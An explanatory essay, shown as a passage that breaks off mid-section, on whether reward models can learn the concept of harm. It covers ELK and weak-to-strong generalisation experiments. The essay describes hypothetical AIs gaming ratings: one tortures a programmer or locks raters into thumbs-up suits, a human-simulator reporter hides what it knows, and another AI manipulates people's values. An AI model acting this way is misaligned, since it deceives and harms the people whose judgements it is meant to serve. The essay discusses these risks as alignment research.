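The learner observes only the person's policy, which is what they do in each state, and has to infer both their reward function R and the planner p that turns R into behaviour. Any reward function can fit, because some planner will turn it into the observed behaviour. This remains true even if the learner is told what the person would do in every state, so observing them for longer does not help.

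Mindermann and Armstrong then measure the simplicity of each pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Some very simple pairs turn out to be useless:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
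- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at every moment, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these pairs of planner and reward from the policy. Any pair that fits the policy is enough to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much simpler than these. Another result is that even a reasonable explanation has a rival that is about as simple. Suppose a person wants R and plans with p. If you reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is identical and the description is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish somebody who wants safe water and is fairly good at getting it from somebody who wants poisoned water and fails in a perfectly systematic way.

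These proofs assume a programming language in which reversing a sign or finding a maximum takes a short program, which is true of ordinary languages. The claim that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than the useless ones is only a conjecture. The evidence for it is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as one. In anchoring, for instance, an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. In one experiment, the number came from their social security numbers, and it had a larger effect on what they would pay for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such details.

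Mindermann and Armstrong do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A learner would need some of these "normative assumptions" too. The Bradley–Terry formula already includes one that hardly anyone would dispute, which is that people don't systematically choose what they don't want. But correcting for mistakes that most people share would take a much more detailed assumption about which choices are mistakes.

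### The direct translator and the human simulator

A more capable system might know that something is harmful even when people don't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how people could access such knowledge. It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. In the main example, the system guards a diamond in a vault. Some actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows a diamond. To predict what happens next, the model may have to represent the theft.

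Developers could train another network, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple situations in which people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter could get all of these right. A direct translator finds what the model represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator predicts what the cameras will show and reports what a person watching them would conclude. Their answers differ only when a person would be wrong, for instance when the thief has tampered with the camera well enough to fool everyone.

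The human simulator predicts human labels, even though it has access to a system that may hold better information than the human labelers. In the water company example, a reward model might read a chemistry model that internally represents the damage the additive does through unknown biology. A direct translator would give the additive a lower score, while a human simulator would report that a person would see nothing wrong with it. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's introduction to the 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

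Training that prefers simple or fast reporters may not produce the direct translator. The direct translator doesn't need to simulate anybody, but translating from an unfamiliar model of the world into human terms could be complicated and slow. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews entries to a contest for solutions, considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster.

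One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change with the model's internal state or are hard to predict, since a human simulator might ignore most of that state. The center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. It uses these numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider consistent with the camera footage, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers would vary with the internal state without revealing what the state represents. The center looks for methods that work even in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it can conceive of a single failure. Such counterexamples don't show how often a method would fail.

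### Why an optimiser finds the cases where functions disagree

Even if two functions disagree on only one case in a million, a search for high scores can find that case, much as best-of-n sampling selects replies that the reward model overrates. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when designers penalise a behaviour they dislike, the next-best option may be the most similar behaviour that avoids the penalty, because the original behaviour scored well on everything else.

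A learned concept of harm acts as a large collection of such penalties. Suppose the 1,000 most effective additives are potent because they interfere with living cells. Raters can recognise 900 of them as toxic, another 50 are toxic but nobody can recognise it, and the remaining 50 are safe for people. A label predictor blocks the 900, which is well worth doing because it reduces the share of toxic compounds among the candidates from 95% to 50%. But nobody can recognise the toxic compounds that remain, and their share of the candidates has risen from 5% to 50%.

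The example works only if harmful additives tend to kill bacteria better than safe ones. If safe compounds did just as well, or if the company stopped at the first adequate one, the search would not particularly favour compounds with hidden harms. Optimisation is most dangerous where causing harm makes the goal easier to reach. This is probably common in medicine and engineering, where meeting safety requirements usually means giving up some performance, but it is not always the case.

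*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth about how accurate the learned function would need to be. Tyre doubts that a reward model slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth agrees, but is concerned about functions that are accurate in most cases and wildly wrong in others. Tyre once tried to read more by counting pages per day and found himself choosing lighter books. Neither of them expects this familiar, mild kind of failure to be lethal, but they worry about a more capable system with options that no one had when the ratings were collected.

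The commenter orthonormal had raised the same concern under Kaj_Sotala's post. He worried about how a highly capable AI would classify things possible only with advanced nanotechnology, or strategies for influencing people that human brains cannot conceptualise, though he did not expect it to classify ordinary human suffering as good. The concept could be extended to the unfamiliar cases in a huge number of ways, and a process that picks the best-scoring action is likely to pick an action where the extension went wrong.

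### Does varied data make the wrong hypotheses contrived?

Another commenter there, Houshalter, imagined an AI that learns that "good" means whatever the programmer calls good, and tortures the programmer until he says the word. Kyre replied that the training set would include pictures and videos of torture labelled "bad". Kyre hoped that, with enough varied examples, the wrong hypotheses would become extremely contrived and the intended one would be the simplest one left.

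Tyre imagines giving an AI a trillion examples of happy and unhappy situations, including many edge cases. He would aim to pin down the concept along every dimension that people care about, rather than to find one exact concept, which may not exist. He would not mind if the AI decided that happy people could be computer emulations, but he would be horrified if it settled for things that act happy and feel nothing. Perhaps a trillion examples would leave the AI free to vary the concept only in ways that do not matter to people.

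This reply works well against most of the million arbitrary functions. For example, if a function ignored harm to left-handed people, one of the examples would soon contradict it. The reply works much less well against label predictors, because people gave all of the trillion labels. More variety adds evidence about how people respond to more kinds of situation, and a label predictor can use all of that evidence.

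Wentworth explains how the torture videos might fail to help. Suppose that during training the AI can lock simulated raters into suits that force them to press "thumbs up". The real raters, watching from outside the simulation, give this a very low rating. An AI whose goal is high ratings from the real raters learns not to do it in the simulation. Outside the simulation, it can lock up the real raters and get excellent ratings. The examples labelled "bad" fit this goal just as well as they fit concern for the raters.

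Tyre's answer depends on the order in which the AI learns things. Early in training, the AI has no detailed model of how people rate it. It has only learned that stabbing, shooting and freezing people are bad, and it might form a general aversion to violating people's bodies before it forms any theory of the rating process. He admits that the AI would have to generalise by an oddly convenient amount. If it generalises too little, it might object to stabbing with one kind of knife but not another. If it generalises too much, it treats all the examples as evidence about the raters. The argument neither shows nor rules out that training would stop between these extremes, but researchers can measure the order in which networks learn things.

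### Does pretraining already supply the concept?

The language models underlying today's reward models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they probably already represent harm in some form. Fine-tuning may then need only to connect the reward score to that concept. If so, the labels only have to pick out one of the model's existing concepts, which is easier than defining a new one.

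Wentworth accepts most of this. He expects a capable AI to form a concept of happiness much like ours without any labelled examples, but he doesn't think having the concept means the AI will pursue it. The AI would also have a concept of the process that produces its ratings, and whenever ratings and happiness differ in training, pursuing ratings gets more reward. He therefore expects training to produce an AI that pursues ratings. A reward model only gives scores, so the corresponding worry is that its scores will follow its concept of human opinion.

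Pretraining does seem to make both harm and a rater's opinion easier to specify. A model trained to predict human writing has had a great deal of practice at predicting what people would say. In the example with 1,000 labels, the label predictor had to fit its extra description into 141 bits. If the model already represents human opinion in detail, pointing to that representation might take only a few bits, and even a small number of predictable mistakes in the labels would then be enough to favor the label predictor. However, fine-tuning makes limited changes to a network and doesn't search through all possible functions. If harm is easier to reach than a rater's opinion, fine-tuning might settle on harm and stay there. We can't determine by argument alone which concept is easier to reach, and researchers have begun to test it.

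### Is harm a natural way to divide the world?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth favours, gives another reason for optimism. According to this hypothesis, many kinds of mind, including human brains and AI systems, will form roughly the same high-level concepts because those concepts reflect structure in the world. Any capable learner that observed Earth for long enough would probably form something like the concept of a tree. If harm is also such a concept, a learner that has seen enough examples should learn it rather than some strange alternative that happens to agree on the labelled cases.

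Cannell defended a similar idea in 2015. He argued that for a given task, data set and amount of computing power, there is a best way to organise the data, apart from differences of encoding, and that learners can differ less and less as they approach it. He pointed out that the first stage of the brain's visual system and the first layers of machine vision systems both learn to detect edges and stripes at particular orientations. Kaj_Sotala replied that this inference also requires that the same organisation is best for brain cells and for computers, and that human brains are close to the best. He thought brains probably come close when they combine sight and touch, but not in recently acquired skills such as abstract mathematics.

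It is doubtful whether harm is as natural a concept as a tree. Kidney failure probably is, since any biologist, human or not, would have reason to distinguish a working organ from a failed one. Humiliation and loss of privacy depend more on how people happen to be made and how they live. Even Wentworth is unsure that happiness is a single natural cluster. He thinks it may be several, with no fact about which of them people mean, and harm may have a similar problem. (Whether "harm" has a right answer at all in unfamiliar cases is a further question.)

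Even if harm is a perfectly natural concept, a system could instead learn to predict what people call harmful, since people's opinions are also part of the world and any system that deals with people has good reason to model them. So the hypothesis helps explain how an AI could come to understand harm, and it makes bizarre substitutes less likely, but it gives no reason to expect harm rather than the label predictor. For additives, the naturalness of organ failure is still somewhat encouraging, because a system that understands kidneys would probably recognise a new way of destroying them, if its score depends on that understanding.

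### What do language models' moral judgements show?

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI risk, argued that GPT-4 had already settled part of this debate. In his view, the model could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person and could explain the nuances, which suggested that human values are much easier to extract from data than Soares and others had expected. His claim concerned only specifying those values, and he conceded that making an AI act on them was a different matter.

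Soares replied that he had never thought understanding was the hard part. He had already warned in the abstract of his 2015 paper that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Barnett was impressed that a model could work through moral dilemmas, and Soares gave the example of knowing what to do when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He said specifying values means finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them as hard as it can, and giving ordinary human answers to dilemmas does not show that anyone has found them.

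Barnett asked whether ordinary people could find such concepts either. Soares said they couldn't do so directly, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by directing an AI towards whatever humans would conclude after long reflection rather than by listing what is good. He thought using a language model's picture of human thinking in place of real people would probably lead to much worse results, because small flaws in how it models human reflection would compound.

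Barnett's evidence counts against the expectation that AI systems would be unable to understand human morality, and makes it more plausible that the concept of harm is available inside a pretrained model. But people can check GPT-4's answers only on moral dilemmas they can judge themselves. On those dilemmas, a model that understands harm and a model that predicts human opinion would give the same answers, so good answers can't show which kind of model GPT-4 is.

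A weakness of Soares's own position is that it is hard to test. Barnett asked him to name something that people could do and upcoming models could not. Soares predicted that a model trained only on writing from before 1990 would not come up with the idea of specifying values indirectly when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this bears only tangentially on the disagreement. A better test would need cases where actual harm differs from what people judge harmful and somebody knows the right answer.

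## Does "harm" have a definite meaning where nobody can judge it?

Such a test assumes there is a right answer, even if few people know it, but in some situations there may not be one. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what you should say if an animal you had taken for a cat later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. You could call it a cat with extraordinary properties, or a new species. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle which is right, because people never needed the word for a creature like that.

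### Open texture

According to Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has what Waismann called open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can remove the vagueness by agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. No such rule can remove open texture. As Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, we can't envisage every situation in which we might have to apply a word, so we can't write rules for all of them.

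Technology can make this philosophical question a practical one. People could once assume that the woman who produced an egg also carried the child and, adoption aside, raised it. Once three different women could do these things, asking which of them was the "real" mother became fruitless. Shapiro and Roberts write that a community can respond by deciding how the word applies to the new cases, using it in more than one sense, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother".

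Some philosophers think words for natural kinds are an exception. On a view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples we call gold, so scientists can discover whether a strange new metal is gold. If harm were a natural kind, they could also discover whether an unfamiliar case is harm. This seems plausible for harms such as organ failure. But Shapiro and Roberts point out that how people classify things often depends on their purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have more reason to group them with oranges. People use the word "harm" to set safety limits, assign blame and award compensation, and a new case might count as harm for one of these purposes but not for another.

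### A hidden poison and a change to minds

Suppose the additive that acts through undiscovered biology slowly destroys an organ. Anyone who knew this would call it harmful. The meaning of "harm" is clear enough here, and people lack only the knowledge of what the additive does to the body.

Now suppose the water company's AI system proposes an additive that causes neighbours to share memories. Ten years later the residents are healthy, do well on every test of mental ability, and say they are content, but many can't tell which memories were originally theirs and no longer care. Has the additive injured them? We currently think of an injury as leaving a particular person worse off, and we assume we can tell where one person's mind ends and another's begins. A scientist could know every fact about the residents' brains and still not know whether to call this an injury.

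This suggests a rough test for whether we lack knowledge or the word lacks a definite meaning in a given case. If you knew all the facts, including what will happen to everyone involved, would you know whether the word applies, or would you still have to decide how to use it? Only in the second case is the meaning unsettled. The two problems are easy to confuse, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not satisfactorily separating them. His cat example starts with whether you can be certain that you saw a cat, which is a different problem from whether a giant, immortal creature would be one.

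People can also know that something is harmful when they lack the concepts to explain it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants as a superintelligent AI might serve us. In one scenario, the humans identify a fungus that is killing the colonies, but they may take only actions that ants can recognise, such as leading infected ants away. They may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. The ants have no concept of a fungus, but a dying colony is plainly bad for them. An AI that refused to act on any harm people couldn't understand might fail us in the same way.

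The memory additive is hard to classify as harmful or harmless. Someone could argue that it harms nobody, since the residents pass every medical and psychological test. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* describes cases in which an existing concept seems to fit a new technology, but applying the concept doesn't express the values the community would endorse after ethical reflection. It also notes that people may disagree about whether they lack a concept or have several that conflict, so even the claim that "harm" has no definite meaning here may be controversial. A reward model that relied on the existing tests would give the additive a good score, and the score would not reveal this controversy.

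### What people would conclude after ideal reflection

On one view, an extension of "harm" is correct if it matches what people would conclude after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts and as much time as they needed. Soares relied on a similar idea when he proposed directing an AI towards the conclusions of long human reflection. Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, also depends on what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were.

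This gives the right answer for the hidden poison, because people who had all the facts would know about the damaged organ. The verdict depends on knowing those facts, so a chemist with a good enough test would reach it without thinking deeply about the nature of harm.

On this view, whether the memory additive is harmful has an answer only if reflection leads people to the same conclusion. Someone who began by valuing independence might find better and better reasons to call the additive harmful, while someone who began by worrying about loneliness might find better and better reasons to welcome it. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects that people may differ both in the values they start with and in how they would refine them. If they do, the standard would have to specify whose reflection counts.

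A more practical objection is that nobody can have a person think for 500 years and report back, so developers can't collect labels from ideal reflection or check an AI system's predictions of what it would conclude. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, a human council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. The council has given up on asking the ants and can only interpret their behaviour. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. The decision is controversial among the humans, and Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaning.

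Humans are better placed than ants because they can learn some physics and take part in the discussion. Smaller experiments might provide some evidence. If a thousand people debated shared memories for a month and their views steadily converged, longer reflection would seem more likely to reach an answer. But a month of debate would be weak evidence about 500 years of reflection, and people sometimes converge because of social pressure rather than good arguments.

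### Are many extensions equally good?

Kaj_Sotala was less troubled by the lack of a single answer. In 2015 he proposed that an AI with new concepts should evaluate each new situation in light of its old values. The history of flight shows how this can work. When aeroplanes arrived, nobody knew whether owning land included owning all the air above it. But a plane flying high enough did landowners little harm, and requiring every owner's permission would have made flying impractical, so the law limited landowners' rights to the air.

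Kaj_Sotala had pictured concepts gaining an extra dimension, so that something could meet all the old criteria and still differ from what people would want if they knew about the new one. The commenter orthonormal was still worried. He expected incredibly many new dimensions, and thought that an AI's best guess about how to extend human values to them would almost surely lead to disaster. If each new dimension is a feature that a situation may or may not have, one such feature splits every familiar situation into two versions, the old one and a new one. Ten features split it into 1,024 versions, only one of which people have ever judged.

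Kaj_Sotala replied that current values probably do not determine the best way to deal with such technologies. He argued that if they leave the answer open, a wide range of possibilities is equally good "pretty much by definition", so an AI could extend our values differently from how we would without doing it worse. He held this view with low confidence, and conceded that building such an AI correctly might require a very human-like design, perhaps even a humanoid body.

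His argument doesn't apply to the hidden poison, because our values already imply that destroying an organ is bad. An AI that approved the additive would be wrong. Much of orthonormal's worry may concern cases like this one, where a new technology does something people would clearly object to if they understood it.

In the memory additive case, it matters what counts as part of our current values. Carlsmith asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practices to this question. But people may still care about extending them in a particular way because it is theirs, even if they can't say what that way is. If our values include a way of extending concepts, they may settle far more questions than our present opinions do. Kaj_Sotala's conclusion would still follow in cases that our values leave open,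 but there would be fewer of these cases. They would also be hard to identify, because we would struggle to tell whether our values imply nothing about a case or we just can't work out what they imply.

Carlsmith gives another reason not to worry about every strange case. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. That question may have no answer, but the features that make the pattern a borderline case may also make it less important. This is a reason to worry less about many odd cases, but not about the memory additive, which would change the mental life of a whole city.

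### Do people extend concepts by using their values?

In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Robert Miles draws on conversations with Alex Flint to argue that an AI can't learn how to extend human concepts without learning human values. He disputes the hope behind the work on direct translators, which is that an AI could learn human concepts from factual questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" and people could then use its answers to judge its plans by their own values.

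Miles argues that people change their concepts when they meet something new enough, and that how they change them depends on what they value. A set of value-neutral questions leaves those values out by design. An AI could therefore learn exactly how people use a concept today and still be unable to predict how they will extend it.

For example, suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a copy that is identical atom for atom. A museum that values the stone's history would say the diamond is gone, but a factory that needs it for a cutting tool would say nothing important has changed. The answer to a seemingly factual question, whether the diamond is still there, depends on what the owner values about it. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) makes a similar claim about concepts in general, that a way of dividing up the world is good only relative to your values, since you use those divisions to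 evaluate situations and choose between actions.

Miles argues for his claim but does not prove it, and it seems too strong for some concepts. Whether the hidden poison destroys an organ depends very little on what anyone values. The way people answer factual questions may also reveal something about their values. But his claim looks right for the memory additive. People would probably answer "Is this still the same person?" according to what they care about in a person, even though the question sounds neutral.

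People express their values when they rate outputs, so reward learning does include values. But ratings of familiar cases mostly record people's judgments, with little about how they revise a concept when it stops working. Court rulings on new technologies and records of ethical debates might teach an AI more about this. Carlsmith compares the task to acculturating an AI into human patterns of reasoning, rather than teaching it mathematics. Armstrong's research programme, set out in *Concept Extrapolation*, treats extending concepts safely as a skill that people have to some degree and that AI systems would need more of.

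Values also depend on concepts. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who prefers the coffee at a bakery inside a courtyard. The only way in is through a building, and she doesn't know it is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

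Rane and colleagues tested two inverse reinforcement learning programs on a similar problem, using simple mazes with shortcuts that some simulated walkers ignored. In the hardest condition, a walker reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes, because reaching it in the other two required a shortcut. The program that inferred only rewards picked the wrong goal with high confidence, while the program that also inferred how the walker understood the maze picked the right one. When 100 people watched the same routes, their judgements were much closer to those of the second program.

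They also derive a limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring what people understand:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

R_max is the size of the largest reward, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The mismatch measures how far the person's beliefs about the effects of actions differ from reality. The multiplier γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. This is a worst case rather than a typical loss, but it suggests that the error could matter most in long-term decisions. Residents who keep drinking the hidden poison lack the knowledge that would change their behaviour, and a learner has to take this into account rather than infer that they value their organs less than other people do.

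### Learning which ways of deciding people trust

Another proposal is for the AI to learn how people think a question should be decided when they can't judge the answer. A person might have no idea whether a very strange future society would be good, but she might still say that a conclusion reached after long thought is likely to be better than a hasty one, or that the people affected should have a say. An AI could look for the principles behind many such judgements and apply them to questions that nobody has answered.

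This could sometimes lead an AI to overrule people's first opinion by their own standards. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that a new additive is harmful. She also trusts a panel of toxicologists that gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether an additive is harmful or safe. If the panel says this one is harmful, she should raise her estimate to about 79%:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

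For hidden poisons, the 90% figure can come from the panel's record on additives whose effects people eventually discovered. That record might not hold for unknown biology, but there is still a fact for the panel to get right. For the memory additive, it isn't clear what "right 90% of the time" would mean. Carlsmith points out that forecasters eventually learn whether their predictions came true, but people never get that feedback in ethics. Philosophers can see which view opinion settles on, but not whether that view is correct.

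People might still trust a procedure for judging the memory additive because it is fair, much as they accept a court's ruling on a case the law did not foresee. The procedure would then help determine the answer rather than reveal an existing one. This seems the most promising of these proposals for cases where "harm" has no definite meaning, since it doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance.

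Its main weakness is that people chose their trusted procedures for familiar questions. Asking those affected is usually a good idea, but the residents who share memories will probably all approve of sharing them. An AI could also learn which procedures people would praise instead of which ones deserve their trust.

### An AI that changes the values it follows

The residents' approval points to a problem for any AI whose goal is to follow human values. A capable AI can change what people value through what it tells them and the technology it gives them. If it is supposed to satisfy whatever people want, it can succeed by making them want things that are easy to provide.

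An AI whose goal is "do what people want" keeps the same goal when people start to want something else. A common argument holds that an agent will protect its goals, because changing them would make it worse at achieving its current ones. That argument gives no reason to expect the AI to guard against changes in what people want.

Developers could tell the AI to follow the values people would have had without its influence. But nobody can survey those hypothetical people, and if the AI were widely used, few real people would be free of its influence. Developers could instead tell it to follow the values people held on a particular date. Those people would have had no considered opinion about shared memories, however, and their descendants might reasonably resent being bound by their views. A ban on threats, addiction and other damaging methods would exclude the worst kinds of influence, but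 the AI could still change people's values through education, persuasion and fashion.

Carlsmith regards manipulation as one of the most urgent cases because people might postpone questions about settling space until better AI systems can help, but those systems could already be able to manipulate them. He thinks that even fairly minimal safety requires a superintelligent AI to extend the concept of manipulation in ways people would endorse, including to methods of influence they can't understand. The AI's concept can differ somewhat from the human one, as long as it withstands the amount of optimisation the AI actually applies to it. For example, an AI that tries to be honest applies less optimisation to its concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

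Changing people's values affects the verdict on the hidden poison much less than the verdict on the memory additive. An AI could persuade residents not to mind losing an organ, but the organ would still fail. Much of the dispute about the additive is over the residents' attitude to it, so an AI that changes that attitude may also change the verdict.

### Missing knowledge and missing meaning

With the hidden poison, people need better tests, longer studies and perhaps AI systems that can find patterns they miss. A vote by the residents on whether it is harmful would be useless, because they would not know the one fact that matters. With the memory additive, people need to decide what they want to protect, and they may need new words, as happened with motherhood. Further brain scans would help them understand the choice, but people would still have to make it.

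Many real cases will involve both. It would be sensible to find out whether the additive also causes dementia before debating whether shared memories are an injury. If it does, most people will reject it and may never need to settle the harder question. Finding the facts first also prevents people from mistaking a dispute about evidence for a disagreement about values.

A reward model scores both additives without distinguishing between these problems. Its score for the hidden poison is either right or wrong. But there may be no correct score for the memory additive until people decide whether they consider it harmful, in which case neither more labels nor a larger model would make the score more accurate. If the water company acts on that score anyway, it will have made the decision for the residents.

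## What do experiments show about transfer beyond the judged cases?

Researchers can't check a reward model's score for the hidden poison, so they test models on questions whose answers they know but withhold during training. In these tests, models are often more accurate than the flawed labels they learn from. However, the improvement was small in the best-known test on reward models, and it can disappear when the cases change.

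### A weak model in place of the person

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model as a stand-in for the human and a large one as a stand-in for a system that people can't supervise properly. Their design has become the standard one:

1. Train the small model, called the weak supervisor, on questions with correct answers, then have it label a new set of questions.
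2. Train the large model, called the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, which shows what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The researchers then test all three models on fresh questions, using correct answers that they hid from the student. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

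performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of the gap, and one that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative result.

Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a student model does better than its supervisor. This is possible because the labels may only have to pick out something the student already learned in pretraining. But training also rewards the student for simply predicting the supervisor's labels, and nothing in the basic design discourages this.

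### Learning from flawed labels

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. When students learned to predict which ChatGPT replies people preferred, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

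This last result matters most here because it is the only one of the three that involved training a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people. They did not know why the results were so much worse for reward modelling than for the language questions, and listed this as an open problem.

Part of the trouble was that students copied their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70 out of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, at least ten of their shared answers must be wrong. Burns and colleagues found students copying mistakes in all three kinds of task. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Further training then made it better at predicting the supervisor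 but worse at the task.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging. If greater capability only made a model better at predicting labels, we would expect larger students to copy more mistakes. The researchers suggest that it may be hard for one pretrained model to learn another's errors, at least from limited data.

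They also tried to discourage the student from copying its supervisor. One method adds a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the text of the conversations without preference labels, which added 10 to 20 percentage points to recovery. Recovery reached 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the best moment, but they describe this step as cheating because they needed the correct answers to find that moment.

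Later work with openly available models shows how much the results depend on the task. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the very small GPT-2 to supervise a model with 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% |
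| CosmosQA (reading and common sense) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% |

The supervisors were about equally accurate and the ceilings were all around 90%, yet one student recovered almost half of the gap and another almost none. The confidence term raised recovery on the science questions to 61%, but on the yes-or-no questions it left the student worse than its supervisor. Lang and colleagues got better results by training the student to identify questions it could answer itself and using its own labels for those, but it still recovered only 15% of the gap on the yes-or-no questions. A developer who got good results on one subject would therefore have little reason to expect them on another, and would need the right answers for that subject to check.

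### Correct labels on easy cases only

People do not have to label cases they can't judge. The water company could train its reward model only on additives whose effects are well known. The labels would then be correct but incomplete, and developers would have to hope that the model applies what it learned to harder cases. Researchers call such transfer easy-to-hard generalisation.

Results are better when language models are trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports experiments with gaps as wide as that between third-grade material and college exams. Models trained on easy questions recovered 70% to 100% of the difference in performance between an unsupervised model and one trained on hard questions. These percentages are not comparable with those from the weak-to-strong experiments, where the lower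 baseline is a weak supervisor instead of an unsupervised model. Easy questions could even be the better training data when labels for hard questions were unreliable or expensive. The benefit may start to shrink when the gap in difficulty becomes large enough. It's not obvious how to measure that gap, because several sensible measures of difficulty gave different results for which questions were hardest.

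In a similar test, described in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), researchers trained reward models on mathematics problems from the three easiest of five levels, then used them to train a policy on harder problems. The resulting policy could outperform one given standard training on problems and answers from all five levels. One likely reason is that the reward model gave feedback on individual steps. A hard problem may need more steps than an easy one, or a cleverer combination of them, but many of the steps resemble those in easier problems.

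These studies suggest that developers should leave a case out rather than guess at its label. They also give some hope that a reward model could judge the compound that slowly damages kidneys. If the model has learned from good labels how toxins injure organs, it may mostly need to combine familiar steps. The hidden poison acts through undiscovered biology, so at least one step would be unfamiliar. The algebra results don't test this kind of transfer, because level-five problems are harder than level-three ones but still use known mathematics.

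### When the new cases are of a different kind

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on. In reward learning, it can arise when people have to label cases that are unfamiliar to them, or when they label familiar cases and developers then use the reward model on unfamiliar ones.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied supervisors that label unfamiliar cases. They compared this to a radiologist who is used to one kind of machine and misreads scans from another. They trained a weak image recogniser on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs they had corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, a stronger model trained on those labels was less accurate than the weak one.

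When the supervisor labelled ordinary photographs, it was 54.9% accurate and the student reached 66.8%. The ceiling was 74.5%, so the student recovered about 61% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Jeon and colleagues then used pictures from wildlife cameras in new places, medical images from other hospitals and satellite images from other periods, and average recovery fell to 1.8%. On the wildlife pictures, the supervisor's labels barely helped the student recognise the animals, although it was capable of doing so. The student was 46.8% accurate, while the same model trained on correct labels reached 94.8%.

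A test closer to harm went less badly. Jeon and colleagues trained a weak model on people's judgements of which replies were more helpful, then had it judge which replies were less harmful. A student trained on those judgements recovered 22% of the gap, compared with 23% when the weak model had learned from judgements about harm. The change of subject seems to have lowered the result very little. However, the first student had three times as much training data, which may have hidden some of the loss, and a language model, rather than people, judged the results.

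Jeon and colleagues raised the 22% to 59% by using three weak supervisors instead of one. Their method starts training on cases where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each of them. It usually learned to give the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without being told which one that was. But on the three sets of real-world images, it raised recovery only to 16%. It also can't correct a mistake that all the supervisors make, which is a serious limit because safety judges often overlook the same harmful replies.

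In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the labels cover familiar cases and the reward model has to score unfamiliar ones. They used three collections of human or AI judgements about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student reward model on a weak supervisor's labels for one collection, then tested it on that collection and the other two of the same kind.

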